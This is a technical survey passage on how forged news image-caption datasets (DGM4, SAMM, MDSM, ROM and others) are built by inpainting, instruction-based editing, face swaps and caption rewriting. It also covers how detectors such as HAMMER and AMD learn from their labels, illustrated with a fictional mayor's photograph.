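The person's latents are present at every step, so the model can fit the light and perspective of the street to the figure, whereas an existing photograph of a street would match only by luck. The fit is still unreliable. *BrushNet* (2024) describes blended latent diffusion as the default for inpainting in widely used software libraries and notes that the underlying model has little information about the mask's border or the context of the kept region. Other models are trained separately for inpainting and receive the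 mask and the masked picture as additional inputs.

The person's outline is also hard to follow on such a coarse grid. Cells along Tesch's hair contain both hair and old sky, so the program must either keep some of the sky or regenerate some of the hair. Mixing latents also has a different effect from mixing pixels. *Order within Chaos* (2026) explains that seams can appear near the border even though the program restored every kept cell, because the decoder uses neighbouring cells to rebuild each part of the picture. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) argues that the shortcut worked well enough in the older Stable Diffusion models because their four-number latents still resembled a small picture and each cell influenced a fairly narrow area.

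### Redrawing the whole photograph

An instruction-following editor needs no mask to replace a background. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which the editor receives a portrait of a woman and the instruction that she is now taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg. The editor returns a picture of the same woman in a street, then covers the street in snow after a further instruction.

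FLUX.1 Kontext encodes the original photograph into latents and arranges them as a sequence of tokens, the units the network processes. A second sequence, which starts as pure noise, becomes the new picture. The program joins the two sequences, and a position code marks which tokens belong to the original. At every step, the network can use the instruction and any part of the original to generate the new picture.

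The network learns from mixtures of a finished picture x and noise ε,

z = (1 − t)x + tε

and its task is to predict the difference ε − x. Suppose one number in the finished picture is 0.2 and the noise is 1.2. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.7 and the difference is 1.0. Subtracting half of that difference gives 0.2, the right value. Real predictions are imperfect, so the program normally takes many small steps, although further training can reduce their number. For training material, Batifol and colleagues collected millions of related pictures with instructions.

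Unlike blended latent diffusion, this method has no step that restores the original latents. Tesch looks similar after the edit because the network has learned to reproduce whatever it isn't instructed to change. Batifol and colleagues measure this similarity by comparing face embeddings from before and after the edit, but the embeddings can be similar even if the wrinkles, the teeth or the pattern on a scarf have changed.

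Editors of this kind make changes that nobody requested. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor beautifying a person in one example and moving an elephant in another. *Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of pixels outside the intended edit that stayed within a small threshold of their original value. On two sets of test instructions, the share was 58% and 57% for FLUX.1 Kontext, and 57% and 48% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. The percentages depend on the threshold and on where one draws the border of the edit.

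Training an editor to follow instructions better can make it change more of the pixels that should stay the same. When developers rewarded the two editors for the quality of the whole picture, their scores for following instructions rose, but the share of those pixels with no noticeable change fell to between 38% and 52%. Xu and colleagues raised the share to between 52% and 63% by giving separate rewards for the edited region and the rest of the picture.

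Companies now advertise consistency across edits. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, promises more precise edits that keep characters and products the same from one round to the next. OpenAI says users of its products create 4 billion images a week, though that total includes images generated from scratch as well as edits.

### The mark of the encoder and decoder

Both latent inpainting and instruction-based editing pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, which cannot rebuild it exactly. The autoencoder shrinks the 60 × 60 pixel face in the crowd photograph described earlier to about 56 cells of four numbers each, so the decoder has to reconstruct 10,800 colour values from about 225 numbers. Avrahami and colleagues found that even pictures that were only encoded and decoded often differed visibly from the originals, and that people can notice such slight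 changes in faces.

Pasting the original pixels back left noticeable seams, and blending by matching gradients instead of brightness changed the colours of the edited area. The solution was to retrain the decoder briefly for each picture until it reproduced the kept region.

Newer autoencoders reproduce images more accurately. Batifol and colleagues encoded and decoded 4,096 photographs and measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.0 decibels for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and 31.1 for FLUX.1's. These correspond to typical errors of about 14 and 7 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Xu and colleagues measured 22.4 decibels, or about 19 levels, in the areas that FLUX.1 Kontext was not meant to edit. The tests used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but most of the unintended change in an instruction-based edit seems to come from the redrawing and not from the autoencoder.

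Masked inpainting also changes the fine detail of regions outside the mask. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, compared these regions before and after inpainting. Encoding and decoding alone reproduced 97% of the shift they found, and the denoising steps added less than 2%.

Nebioglu and colleagues trace the shift to how an autoencoder learns. Its training largely penalises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. The camera's noise is random and the latents can't store it, so the decoder minimises this penalty by outputting the noise's average, which is zero. Modern autoencoders also train on other penalties meant to keep pictures crisp, but the researchers still found a loss of fine detail in these models.

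A detector can easily pick up this mark without recognising anything the model generated. One detector that looks for frequency patterns flagged 1% of real photographs as fake. When Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder and changed nothing else, the detector flagged 91%. It also flagged 88% of inpainted pictures in which they had replaced all the generated content with the original, leaving only the processed surroundings. Their edits were mostly small and the unedited region was usually the background, whereas in a background replacement the unedited region is the person. They also found a weaker mark in portraits than in cluttered indoor scenes, so it may be fainter on Tesch's face than on most of their backgrounds.

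The table compares the methods.

| Method | The person in the forgery | Edge of the person | The new scene | Mark of the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out and pasting | The camera's pixels, with adjusted colours | Fringe from the old background | May contradict the person's light, perspective or focus | None, if the new scene is a photograph |
| Inpainting with latents | Rebuilt from the original latents | Seams; bits of old background | Generated to fit the person, not always successfully | On the whole picture |
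| Instruction-based editing | Generated anew; details may change | No border | Generated together with the person | On the whole picture |

A picture made by instruction-based editing is hard to classify as either edited or generated, because it started as a photograph but none of its pixels come directly from the camera.

### What counts as the altered region

For a pasted figure, the matte can be used almost directly as the label. The only remaining step is to choose the α value at which a pixel partly covered by hair counts as part of the new background.

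After inpainting, researchers can label either the region they meant to change or the pixels that did change. The mask they gave the program covers only the intended region, so it labels Tesch's face as authentic, although the decoder has rebuilt every pixel of it. The autoencoder's mark is then present in pixels labelled authentic as well as in those labelled altered, so it can help a detector trained on these labels to recognise that a picture is forged, but not to locate the forgery. If the researchers instead label every pixel that changed at all, the label covers the whole picture and doesn't show what the forger did.

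One compromise is to ignore changes below a threshold size. *SR-Edit* (2026) tested this on edited pictures in which people had marked the region that was meant to change. The average change was 2.3 times as large inside that region as outside it, and 7.7 times as large once the threshold had removed small differences. The changes outside were faint and scattered, while those inside formed coherent areas.

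A threshold is riskier for backgrounds. If the forger replaces a grey sky with one that is 5 levels darker, the change is smaller than an older autoencoder's typical error of 14 levels. A threshold high enough to exclude the rebuilt face would also exclude the new sky. *M^3* discarded any outline covering more than 70% of the picture, a rule that would remove many replaced backgrounds.

An instruction-following editor does not provide a mask of the area it was meant to change. To obtain one, Xu and colleagues had a language model identify the object the instruction referred to. A segmentation network then marked that object in the original and edited pictures, and they combined the two areas to estimate where the change should have been. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because their detector has to give coordinates only for altered faces.

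Grounding scores can also be misleading. If Tesch fills 20% of the picture and the label covers the other 80%, a detector that marks the entire picture gets an intersection over union of 0.8 without locating anything.

### Another street or the sea floor

If the forger replaces the quay with the sea floor, so that Tesch appears to speak underwater in a dry coat, a detector can catch the forgery without relying on traces in the pixels. A multimodal language model can identify the scene as impossible, and a model such as CLIP can measure how poorly the image matches a caption about a ferry terminal. Changing the caption to mention the sea floor would improve the match, but the scene would still be impossible.

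Other backgrounds are ordinary and conflict only with the caption. Avrahami and colleagues gave one of their pictures a beach, a large mountain and the Great Pyramid of Giza as backgrounds. People pose in front of all of these, but none fits a caption about opening a terminal in Port Calder. The flooded street doesn't fit that caption either, unless the forger makes an aligned forgery by rewriting the caption to say that Tesch is visiting flood victims.

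If the new background is another street or quay, the scene and the caption may both look plausible. The detector must then rely on traces in the pixels, such as fringes, seams and contradictory light, or on evidence beyond the image and caption, such as another photographer's picture of the same event. A legible street sign or a known building might help, but only if the detector can connect it to a place.

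Researchers can choose how plausible their training forgeries are. In *AutoSplice*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2023) used DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, to alter objects in news photographs from VisualNews. Annotators replaced a term in the caption with a similar one that no longer fitted the original picture, and the generator filled the object's region to match. The team kept only results that at least three annotators agreed had no obvious flaws, which left 3,621 forgeries. Nichols and colleagues asked for new content of the same kind, such as one sky in place of another, so comparing the image with its caption usually reveals no mismatch.

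Absurd backgrounds are easier to recognise, but a detector trained mainly on them could score well by learning to label strange scenes as fake. It would then miss forgeries set on an ordinary street, and it might flag genuine news photographs of stage sets, costumed protesters or a boat left on a road by a storm.

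## How captions are rewritten

To make a false caption, researchers can borrow a real one from another photograph, change a few words or have a language model write a new one. Three datasets of altered news images and captions use these methods: DGM4 by Shao and colleagues, SAMM by Shen and colleagues and MDSM by Zhang and colleagues. Their procedures produce very different results when applied to the same caption, such as the one for the quay photograph, "Mayor Nora Tesch opens the new ferry terminal in Port Calder on Tuesday."

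### Borrowed captions and reversed sentiment

To make one kind of false caption in DGM4, a program finds the name of the main person in the original caption and searches the collection for a different caption with the same name. It compares the two using Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into embeddings, and accepts the new caption only if the similarity is low. Tesch's photograph could end up with "Nora Tesch leaves the council chamber after losing a vote on school closures." The program would probably reject "Mayor Nora Tesch cuts the ribbon at Port Calder's ferry terminal", which is a true caption for the photograph. But a true caption that is worded differently enough, such as "Nora Tesch on the quayside", might still be accepted.

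Each borrowed caption originally accompanied a real news photograph, so its wording contains no trace of editing. Only the pairing is false.

The other procedure in DGM4 reverses the sentiment of a caption. The language model RoBERTa sorts the captions into positive, negative and neutral. A second model, trained on the positive and negative captions, then replaces words that express a feeling with their opposites. Tesch's caption contains no word that expresses a feeling, but if it read "Mayor Nora Tesch celebrates the new ferry terminal", the model might change "celebrates" to "mourns" and leave the rest unchanged.

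Shao and colleagues randomly paired these captions with altered and unaltered pictures. They took the new faces from a collection of celebrity portraits and did not adjust the captions to match. A DGM4 forgery can therefore show someone else's face at the lectern above a caption that still names Tesch.

### Replacing the name

In SAMM, the caption changes along with the face:

1. A program picks a celebrity at random from a library of portraits and names, and swaps that person's face into the photograph.
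2. A language model lists the people named in the caption.
3. A multimodal model receives the original face, cropped from the photograph, together with the list. It picks the name that belongs to the face or answers that none of them does.
4. The program replaces that name with the celebrity's throughout the caption and labels the new words as altered.

If the celebrity is Senator Dina Holm, the caption becomes "Mayor Dina Holm opens the new ferry terminal in Port Calder on Tuesday." The name matches the face, but the title is wrong because the program left "Mayor" in place.

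SAMM also contains pairs with an edited facial expression. For these, a language model adds a matching emotion to the caption without changing the event. The additions can be clumsy. One published example describes a finance minister as "under a cloud due to his current sadness".

### Matching the name to the face

If the caption names only Tesch, the multimodal model only has to decide whether the face is hers. The task is harder if the caption reads "Mayor Nora Tesch and harbour master Olav Brandt open the new ferry terminal", because the model must match the face to one of two names. It receives only the cropped face, so it cannot use clues such as who is standing at the lectern. It may recognise a president, but with a small-town mayor it can do little more than guess from apparent age and sex.

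If it wrongly picks Brandt, the new caption will mention "Mayor Nora Tesch and harbour master Dina Holm". But in the picture, Holm's face has replaced Tesch's, and Brandt is still there. The word labels are still correct, because those words did change, but the picture and the caption contradict each other.

Models that write news captions can also misname people or leave them out. *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning* (2023) gives examples of both errors from a model without a separate module for naming faces.

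The list of names can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues told the language model to leave out fictional characters and surnames that do not identify a particular person, so a caption that mentions only "Tesch" might yield no name at all. For each task given to the models, they checked 500 random samples and found more than 95% acceptable. Up to 5% of name swaps could therefore have a bad list and another 5% a bad match, or as many as one in ten in total.

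### Captions written from the picture

MDSM uses a similar matching step, but a multimodal model called Qwen2-VL then writes a new caption. A program extracts all the names from the original caption and replaces the name of the person whose face was removed with the name of the person whose face was inserted. Qwen2-VL receives the updated list of names and the altered picture. For the forgery on the quay, it might write "Dina Holm addresses supporters on the waterfront, outlining an ambitious vision for the region's future."

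The model isn't given the original caption, so the new one leaves out Port Calder and Tuesday unless they are visible in the picture. It also leaves out the word "Mayor", so it no longer conflicts with Holm's real office. Without the corrected list, the model could have recognised Holm only from the swapped face, if at all.

The text labels in MDSM do not always match what happened to the caption. In the class with only a face swap, Zhang and colleagues change the name in the caption to fit the new face but still label the text as authentic, whereas SAMM labels the same change as a text manipulation. In another class, Qwen2-VL writes a new caption from the unaltered photograph and the correct names. If it writes "Nora Tesch speaks at a lectern by the harbour", nothing in the pair is false, but the label is still "fabricated" because a model wrote the caption.

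Wang and colleagues reused the face forgeries from MDSM and added images with replaced backgrounds, some with fabricated captions. *Latent Reconstruction from Generated Data for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2025) also uses generated captions for training but tests the detector on real misinformation.

### The argument for aligned forgeries

Shen et al. and Zhang et al. both object to DGM4 editing pictures and captions independently. They argue that random edits leave a contradiction between picture and caption, which makes the forgery easy to detect. People who forge news to deceive avoid such contradictions, so a detector trained on random edits learns to look for a flaw that real forgeries lack.

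Neither group gives a count of real cases to show that forgers keep picture and caption consistent. The claim is plausible, since a forger who wants to be believed has good reason to avoid an obvious mismatch. Out-of-context pairs also depend on the picture seeming to fit the words, but the forgers who make them get that fit by choosing a suitable photograph, so these pairs are little evidence of how people caption the photographs they edit.

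Shao and colleagues' own experiments show how much a detector relies on the contradiction. Their detector, HAMMER, should be good at finding one. Like CLIP, it learns to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, but its training also pushes those of altered pairs apart. Further layers then compare parts of the picture with individual words. Shao and colleagues removed the caption or the picture, together with the parts of the network that process it, and measured the accuracy again:

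| Forgeries in the test | Picture and caption | Picture only | Caption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | 86.8% | 86.1% | – |
| Altered captions | 87.4% | – | 72.2% |

The caption made almost no difference to how well HAMMER detected altered pictures. HAMMER evidently found most of these forgeries from the face alone, so a better caption would not have hidden them. Access to the picture improved detection of altered captions by 15 percentage points, which gives the argument about contradictions some support for those forgeries.

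Even without the picture, HAMMER's AUC for altered captions was 0.76, well above chance. Borrowed captions are genuine text, so their writing can't be what gives them away. The reversed sentiment words in other captions may sound odd, or the search for a second caption may favour famous people, who have more captions to choose from. Some of what a detector learns from DGM4 therefore has nothing to do with contradictions between caption and picture.

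HAMMER's ability to find contradictions also seems narrow. According to *DGM4+* (2025), training on edits to faces and words leaves it poorly prepared for images in which a person does not fit the background. A detector that had learned to look for contradictions in general should do better.

### Does alignment make detection harder?

HAMMER does better on SAMM, where the new name matches the new face, than on DGM4, which is evidence against the idea that contradictions made DGM4 easy. Shao and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.4% on the whole of DGM4, and Shen and colleagues report 92.4% on SAMM. HAMMER also marks altered words more accurately in SAMM, with an F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.71 in DGM4. The share of forgeries does not explain the difference in accuracy, because a program that always answered "altered" would score about 66% on DGM4 and only 57% on SAMM.

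One likely reason is that every forgery in SAMM has both an altered face and an altered caption, so the detector can succeed by finding either. In DGM4, only 21% of the forgeries have both. Another 59% have an altered picture and an untouched caption, and 19% have an altered caption and an untouched face. A detector that ignored captions could in principle catch every forgery in SAMM, but it could not catch this last group in DGM4.

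HAMMER was still 92.0% accurate when tested on people who did not appear in the training set, so it is unlikely to have memorised the names of the celebrities that Shen and colleagues inserted into captions.

For a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested five detectors on pairs from the Guardian, once with the aligned forgeries of MDSM and once with those of DGM4. ViLT is a general network for pictures and text, HAMMER++ is a revised HAMMER, and FKA-Owl and AMD build on multimodal language models. AMD, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, answers a multiple-choice question about which parts of the pair are altered. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

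| Detector | MDSM (aligned) | DGM4 (not aligned) |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 85.3% | 68.3% |
| HAMMER | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| HAMMER++ | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| FKA-Owl | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| AMD | 91.4% | 84.6% |

None of the five did worse on the aligned forgeries, and three did considerably better. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that existing datasets are "easily detectable" because of their contradictions. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, since the two datasets also differ in their face swappers, mix of forgeries and how their captions were produced. To isolate it, researchers would have to pair the same altered pictures with matching captions in one version and conflicting captions in another, with the same amount of editing in both.

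Alignment could still matter when the traces in the picture are weak, for example after heavy compression, because the detector would have to rely more on the words. Even if aligned forgeries are easier to detect after training on similar ones, a detector trained only on DGM4 may miss them. To test the claim that random edits teach the wrong skill, researchers would have to train a detector on one kind of forgery and test it on the other.

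In *OmniVL-Guard*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on a mixture that included SAMM, MDSM, DGM4 and the unedited out-of-context pairs of NewsCLIPpings. On the combined test pairs, HAMMER, which was designed for DGM4, scored 71.2%, and AMD, which was designed for aligned forgeries, scored 65.3%. Both scored far lower than they had on single datasets. This may be partly because out-of-context pairs have no edits to find. Each detector may also have relied on patterns in a single dataset that were less useful in the mixture.

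### Checking names against facts

Shen and colleagues argue that a detector needs outside knowledge to catch a forgery whose picture and caption agree. Their detector, RamDG, searches for the people named in the caption in the same celebrity library that supplied the new faces. The library contains each person's gender, birth year, occupation and main achievements, along with three pictures. RamDG adds the facts to the caption and compares one of the pictures with the news photograph. During training, it also learns to give a celebrity's entry an embedding close to those of news about that person.

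With all this information, RamDG reached 94.7% accuracy on SAMM. Without it, accuracy was 91.0%, slightly below HAMMER's. Most of the gain came from the written facts, which alone raised accuracy to 93.7%, while the pictures alone raised it only to 91.2%. Occupation was the most useful fact, since leaving it out lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for achievements, 0.3 for gender and 0.1 for birth year.

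Occupation probably helps because SAMM chooses the new person at random. Replacing the name makes the caption match the new face, but the person often doesn't fit the event. One of SAMM's examples puts a member of a Gulf ruling family outside a court in Haiti. "Mayor Dina Holm" is a milder case, since the library would list Holm as a senator. A forger who wanted to discredit a particular senator would choose an event that a senator might attend, so a list of occupations would help less.

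RamDG's advantage may not come entirely from checking these facts. Shen and colleagues also tested it on people absent from the training set, without looking up facts about them, and it still scored 94.1%. These cases do not seem easier, since HAMMER scored about the same on them as on the full test set. Training with the facts may have improved the network in a way that persists without them. If so, the high score is weaker evidence that RamDG detects when a caption conflicts with what is known about a person.

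### The style of one caption writer

Fabricated captions bring a new risk that a detector will score well by learning to recognise the style of the model that wrote them. In MDSM, for example, Qwen2-VL wrote every caption labelled as fabricated, while the others came from news organisations, with at most a name replaced.

Two example captions from Zhang and colleagues show how much the styles can differ. The fabricated one, in which Benjamin Netanyahu and Elon Musk "discuss global innovation and future collaborations in high-level meeting", could accompany almost any picture of two powerful men. The genuine one describes an odd and specific event, in which a comedian in Zurich throws wads of cash at Sepp Blatter while FIFA's executive committee is meeting. These two captions may not be typical of the dataset, but a model that has only a photograph and some names will often have to be vague.

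Rewriting can change a text's style without changing whether it is true. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) found that language models could rewrite false texts while largely preserving their meaning, and suggested that this might make the texts more deceptive. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a detector learns style instead of truth. They used a language model to rewrite true and false texts from 16 datasets, and arranged them so that traces of rewriting were associated with one label in training and the other in the test.

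The accuracy of a detector based on the language model DeBERTa fell from 80.2% to 11.2%. Blind guessing would have done much better, so the style of the texts must have misled the detector. Wan and colleagues then had a language model summarise the texts before training and testing, which removed some of the differences in style. Accuracy rose to 36.2%, still less than half the original figure. Their test was deliberately extreme and used texts without pictures, but writer and label are also very closely linked in MDSM.

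Zhang and colleagues tested whether AMD works on captions from models it was not trained on. They trained it on image-caption pairs from the New York Times with captions by Qwen2-VL, then tested it on captions by Qwen-VL, X-InstructBLIP, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. Its average precision stayed above 76% on pairs from the New York Times and above 53% on pairs from other outlets.

For captions fabricated by Qwen2-VL itself, the corresponding figures were 79.8% and 57.5%. If the two sets of results are comparable, a new caption generator lowered average precision by less than 5 points, while a new outlet lowered it by more than 20. AMD does not seem to depend on quirks specific to Qwen2-VL.

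The detector may still depend on a style that language models share. All four models that wrote the captions are multimodal language models from about the same period, and Qwen-VL is the direct predecessor of Qwen2-VL. The test included neither false captions written by people, which a detector of machine style would tend to miss, nor true captions written by a language model, which it would tend to flag. Zhang and colleagues withhold their instructions to the model because they could be misused, so other researchers cannot easily extend the dataset in the same way.

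Fabricated captions were also harder for AMD to detect than edited faces. On the New York Times, its average precision was 88.5% for changed expressions and 79.8% for fabricated text. On other outlets, the figures were 71.4% and 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the deceptive quality of text written by multimodal models. But Shao and colleagues also found captions harder than faces in DGM4, where none of the captions were written by such models, and the hardest type was the reversal of sentiment words. A face edit changes hundreds or thousands of pixels and can leave traces in many of them, while replacing "celebrates" with "mourns" changes only one word and can leave the caption plausible.

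## How altered pictures and captions are assembled into training sets

To build a training set from altered pictures and captions, researchers must decide which edits to combine, how many genuine picture-caption pairs to add and what the labels should record. DGM4 was the first large dataset to combine edited news pictures with edited captions, and most later ones follow its general design.

### One news pair in DGM4

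Shao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond*, build their dataset from VisualNews. They first remove pictures that have no clearly visible face or too many faces. They keep only captions that have between 5 and 30 words and contain a verb. They then use CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and remove pairs with a similarity below 0.2, because some VisualNews captions have little to do with their pictures. The photograph of Mayor Tesch on the quay would probably pass, since it shows one large face and its caption has 13 words and a verb.

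Genuine and altered pairs all come from this filtered pool, so a detector can't use the presence of a face to tell the two apart. But the pool also contains no genuine news pictures without a face, such as one of an empty flooded street.

A program then uses either SimSwap or InfoSwap to replace the largest face, here Tesch's, with a random one from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits. Afterwards it counts the faces again, and if the number has changed, the swap went badly wrong. This check misses a seam along the jaw or a mismatched skin tone, so forgeries with such flaws can stay in the dataset.

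For the expression edits, a classifier first sorts the faces into positive (happy) and negative (angry, disgusted, fearful, sad or surprised). It sorts neutral faces by their second-strongest emotion. A prize winner who looks surprised would therefore count as negative and be edited to smile.

The caption is either borrowed from another photograph or has its sentiment reversed, as described in the previous section. The program rejects a borrowed caption if its original photograph looks very similar to the one on the quay, because the two photographs may show the same event.

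Three versions of the picture (original, swapped face, edited expression) and three of the caption (original, borrowed, reversed) make nine combinations. One is genuine and the other eight are DGM4's altered classes. Tesch's caption is neutral, so it has no sentiment to reverse, which leaves five possible forgeries.

DGM4 contains 77,426 genuine and 152,574 altered pairs. Shao and colleagues count the edits as follows:

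| Edit | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Face swap | 66,722 |
| Expression edit | 56,411 |
| Borrowed caption | 43,546 |
| Reversed sentiment | 18,588 |

These figures add up to 185,267, which is more than the number of altered pairs because the 32,693 pairs with edits to both picture and caption are counted twice.

The next step applies the random compression and blur mentioned earlier to half of the pool, including genuine pairs. If only forgeries were blurred, a detector could learn to treat blur as evidence of forgery.

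The last step divides the pairs into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 7:1:2. No original has versions in both the training and test sets. Borrowed captions could still appear in both, so Shao and colleagues also remove duplicate captions. However, the split does not separate the celebrity portraits, so the same celebrity's face can appear in both training and test forgeries. The program makes 66,722 swaps from 30,000 portraits, using each portrait about twice on average.

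### What the labels record

Suppose a forgery combines a swapped face with the borrowed caption "Nora Tesch leaves the council chamber after losing a vote on school closures." Its label has four parts:

- **Verdict:** altered.
- **Type:** a yes or no for each of the four edits, here 1, 0, 1, 0.
- **Face box:** the corners of a rectangle around the swapped face. For an untouched picture, all four coordinates are 0.
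- **Words:** a 1 or 0 for each word. "Nora Tesch" gets 0, because the name appears in both captions. "Leaves", "the council chamber", "losing", "a vote" and "school closures" get 1, while the connecting words "after" and "on" get 0.

Nine of the 13 words therefore count as altered, although nobody edited them. In a caption with reversed sentiment, a label of 1 means that a language model inserted the word. The detector has to learn to recognise both mismatches and edits from the same kind of label.

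### What later datasets changed

SAMM, by Shen and colleagues, contains 260,970 picture-caption pairs. About 111,000 are genuine, 80,000 have a swapped face and name, and 69,000 have an edited facial expression with a matching emotion in the caption. The inserted faces belong to named celebrities. Because picture and caption always change together, SAMM has only two altered classes.

To make the collection more varied, Shen and colleagues also compared each picture with all the others and removed those with a high total similarity. This may have removed many of the most typical news photographs, such as pictures of politicians at lecterns, because they resemble thousands of others.

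Zhang and colleagues drew the 441,423 image-caption pairs in MDSM from five outlets, the four in VisualNews plus the New York Times. This lets researchers train a detector on one outlet and test it on the others. MDSM has about 30,000 named portraits and five classes of altered pairs. It labels the type of edit and the face box, but not individual words.

ROM, by Wang and colleagues, extends MDSM with replaced backgrounds and wholly generated pictures. Each new kind of picture comes with either a news caption or a fabricated one, which brings the number of altered classes to nine. The new pictures come from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The dataset has 704,456 picture-caption pairs, each with a written explanation, typically about 130 tokens long, of why it counts as genuine or altered.

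*Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines synthetic forgeries with misleading posts made by people in its OmniFake dataset. Of the 98,592 pairs, 49,034 are genuine, 24,832 are synthetic forgeries, and 24,726 are misleading posts from Fakeddit, a collection of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The dataset's "object or background replacement" class differs from the background replacement described above. It uses only pictures without people. A language model rewrites the description of one object, such as its colour or type, and an inpainting model redraws that object.

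Eight master's students sorted 600 OmniFake samples into five classes (genuine, human-made, altered picture, altered text, or both altered) and were right 40% of the time. Li and colleagues regard this as evidence that the forgeries are deceptive, but someone who always answered "genuine" would have been right about half the time if the sample had the same mix as the dataset. The students also had to tell a misleading headline written by a person from one altered by a model, which is hard even for someone who knows that the headline is false. In a second, more convincing test, people mistook 77% of 300 generated pictures for real ones.

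Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *T-IMPACT*, ask how much an edit changes the story. Their 98,786 image-caption pairs come from a public collection of international news pages. Of these, 9,656 are genuine, 48,677 have an altered picture, 35,357 have an altered caption and 5,096 have both. A multimodal model lists people, objects and signs in the photograph, and other networks outline them. An inpainting program then removes, replaces or changes one of them. For example, it might remove the ferry from the photograph of the quay.

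Each forgery gets a severity score, calculated from five estimates between 0 and 1:

severity = 0.35 × importance of the object + 0.25 × incongruity + 0.20 × contradiction + 0.15 × salience + 0.05 × (1 − visibility)

If removing the ferry scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 on these, the severity would be 0.61. Singh and colleagues then adjusted the scores to fit the ratings that three people gave to 500 forgeries. The correlation with human judgement was still only 0.12, compared with 0.43 between one rater and the average of the other two. The severity labels are therefore a weak guide to what readers would find serious, though this does not affect the labels for the edit's location.

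The table also includes AutoSplice, the small set of news photographs with objects altered by DALL-E 2, and MFC-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that tests multimodal language models on fact-checking. MFC-Bench has a class of pictures with changed backgrounds, but it is a test set, not a training set.

| Dataset | Size | Genuine material | Altered classes and main picture tools | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
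| AutoSplice | 3,621 forgeries | VisualNews | Replaced objects (DALL-E 2) | Altered region |
| DGM4 | 230,000 pairs, 66% altered | VisualNews | 8: face swaps (SimSwap, InfoSwap), expression edits (HFGI, StyleCLIP), two caption edits, combinations | Type, face box, words |
| SAMM | 260,970 pairs, 57% altered | VisualNews, GoodNews | 2: face swaps and expression edits with the same tools as DGM4, always with a matching caption | Type, face box, words |
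| MDSM | 441,423 pairs | VisualNews, GoodNews, N24News | 5: face swaps (SimSwap, e4s), expression and age edits (HFGI, StyleCLIP), fabricated captions, combinations | Type, face box |
| ROM | 704,456 pairs | The same five outlets as MDSM | 9: MDSM's classes plus replaced backgrounds and generated pictures (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and others) | Type, face box, written reasons |
| OmniFake | 98,592 pairs, 50% misleading or altered | Fakeddit, VisualNews | 4: human-made, altered picture (SimSwap, e4s, HyperSwap, HFGI, SDXL, FLUX), altered text, both | Class, face box, words |
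| T-IMPACT | 98,786 pairs, 90% altered | International news pages | 3: altered picture (LaMa, SDXL), altered caption, both | Type, box, exact region, words, severity |
| MFC-Bench | Over 30,000 samples | Earlier datasets | Changed backgrounds, among other edits | Real or altered |

### How HAMMER learns from the labels

HAMMER, the detector that Shao and colleagues built for DGM4, uses all four parts of the label. Its training minimises the sum of five losses.

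The contrastive loss compares one embedding of the whole picture with one of the whole caption. For a genuine picture I and its caption T⁺, it is

L = −log [exp(S(I, T⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(S(I, Tₖ⁻)/τ)]

S is the similarity of two embeddings, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The Tₖ⁻ are captions that do not match the picture, including captions from altered pairs. If τ is 0.1, the true caption has a similarity of 0.8, and two wrong captions have 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is −2.95. If the first wrong caption's similarity rose to 0.7, the loss would rise to −0.99, so training pushes that caption away from the picture. HAMMER averages this loss with three similar ones: one starts from the caption, one compares pictures with pictures, and one compares captions with captions.

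The method treats an altered pair as a complete mismatch. After a face swap on the quay, the lectern and the ferry still fit the caption, but training pushes the embeddings of the picture and caption apart. HAMMER++ therefore adds a loss that compares the whole picture's embedding with those of individual words, and the whole caption's embedding with those of small patches of the picture. Shao and colleagues intend this to preserve the match between unaltered parts. But as they define the loss, the unaltered words of an altered caption are still used as examples of a mismatch.

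There are two classification losses, one for the verdict and one for the type of edit. Each is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

The remaining two losses teach grounding. For the face box, HAMMER adds the differences between the predicted and true coordinates to a penalty for poor overlap. Ordinary intersection over union is 0 for any two boxes that do not touch, however far apart they are. HAMMER uses a generalised version that also accounts for distance, so a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. For the caption, the detector classifies each word as altered or not. A slowly updated copy of the network provides a second prediction for each word, which is meant to keep the detector from overfitting to noise in the captions.

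Shao and colleagues retrained HAMMER with individual losses left out. Accuracy on the verdict fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without the labels for the type of edit, but only to 86.0% without the contrastive loss. It fell by 0.1 points without the face boxes and 0.2 points without the word labels. The type labels therefore contributed much more to the verdict than contrastive learning, which Shao and colleagues call indispensable.

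### Answering a question and giving reasons

AMD, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, replaces HAMMER's separate outputs with written text. It builds on Florence-2, a small multimodal model. Its input is the picture, the caption and a multiple-choice question whose six options range from no manipulation to an edited expression with a fabricated caption. AMD writes the option it chooses and, if it detects an altered face, the coordinates of a box around it. The main training loss penalises AMD for giving a low probability to each successive token of the correct answer.

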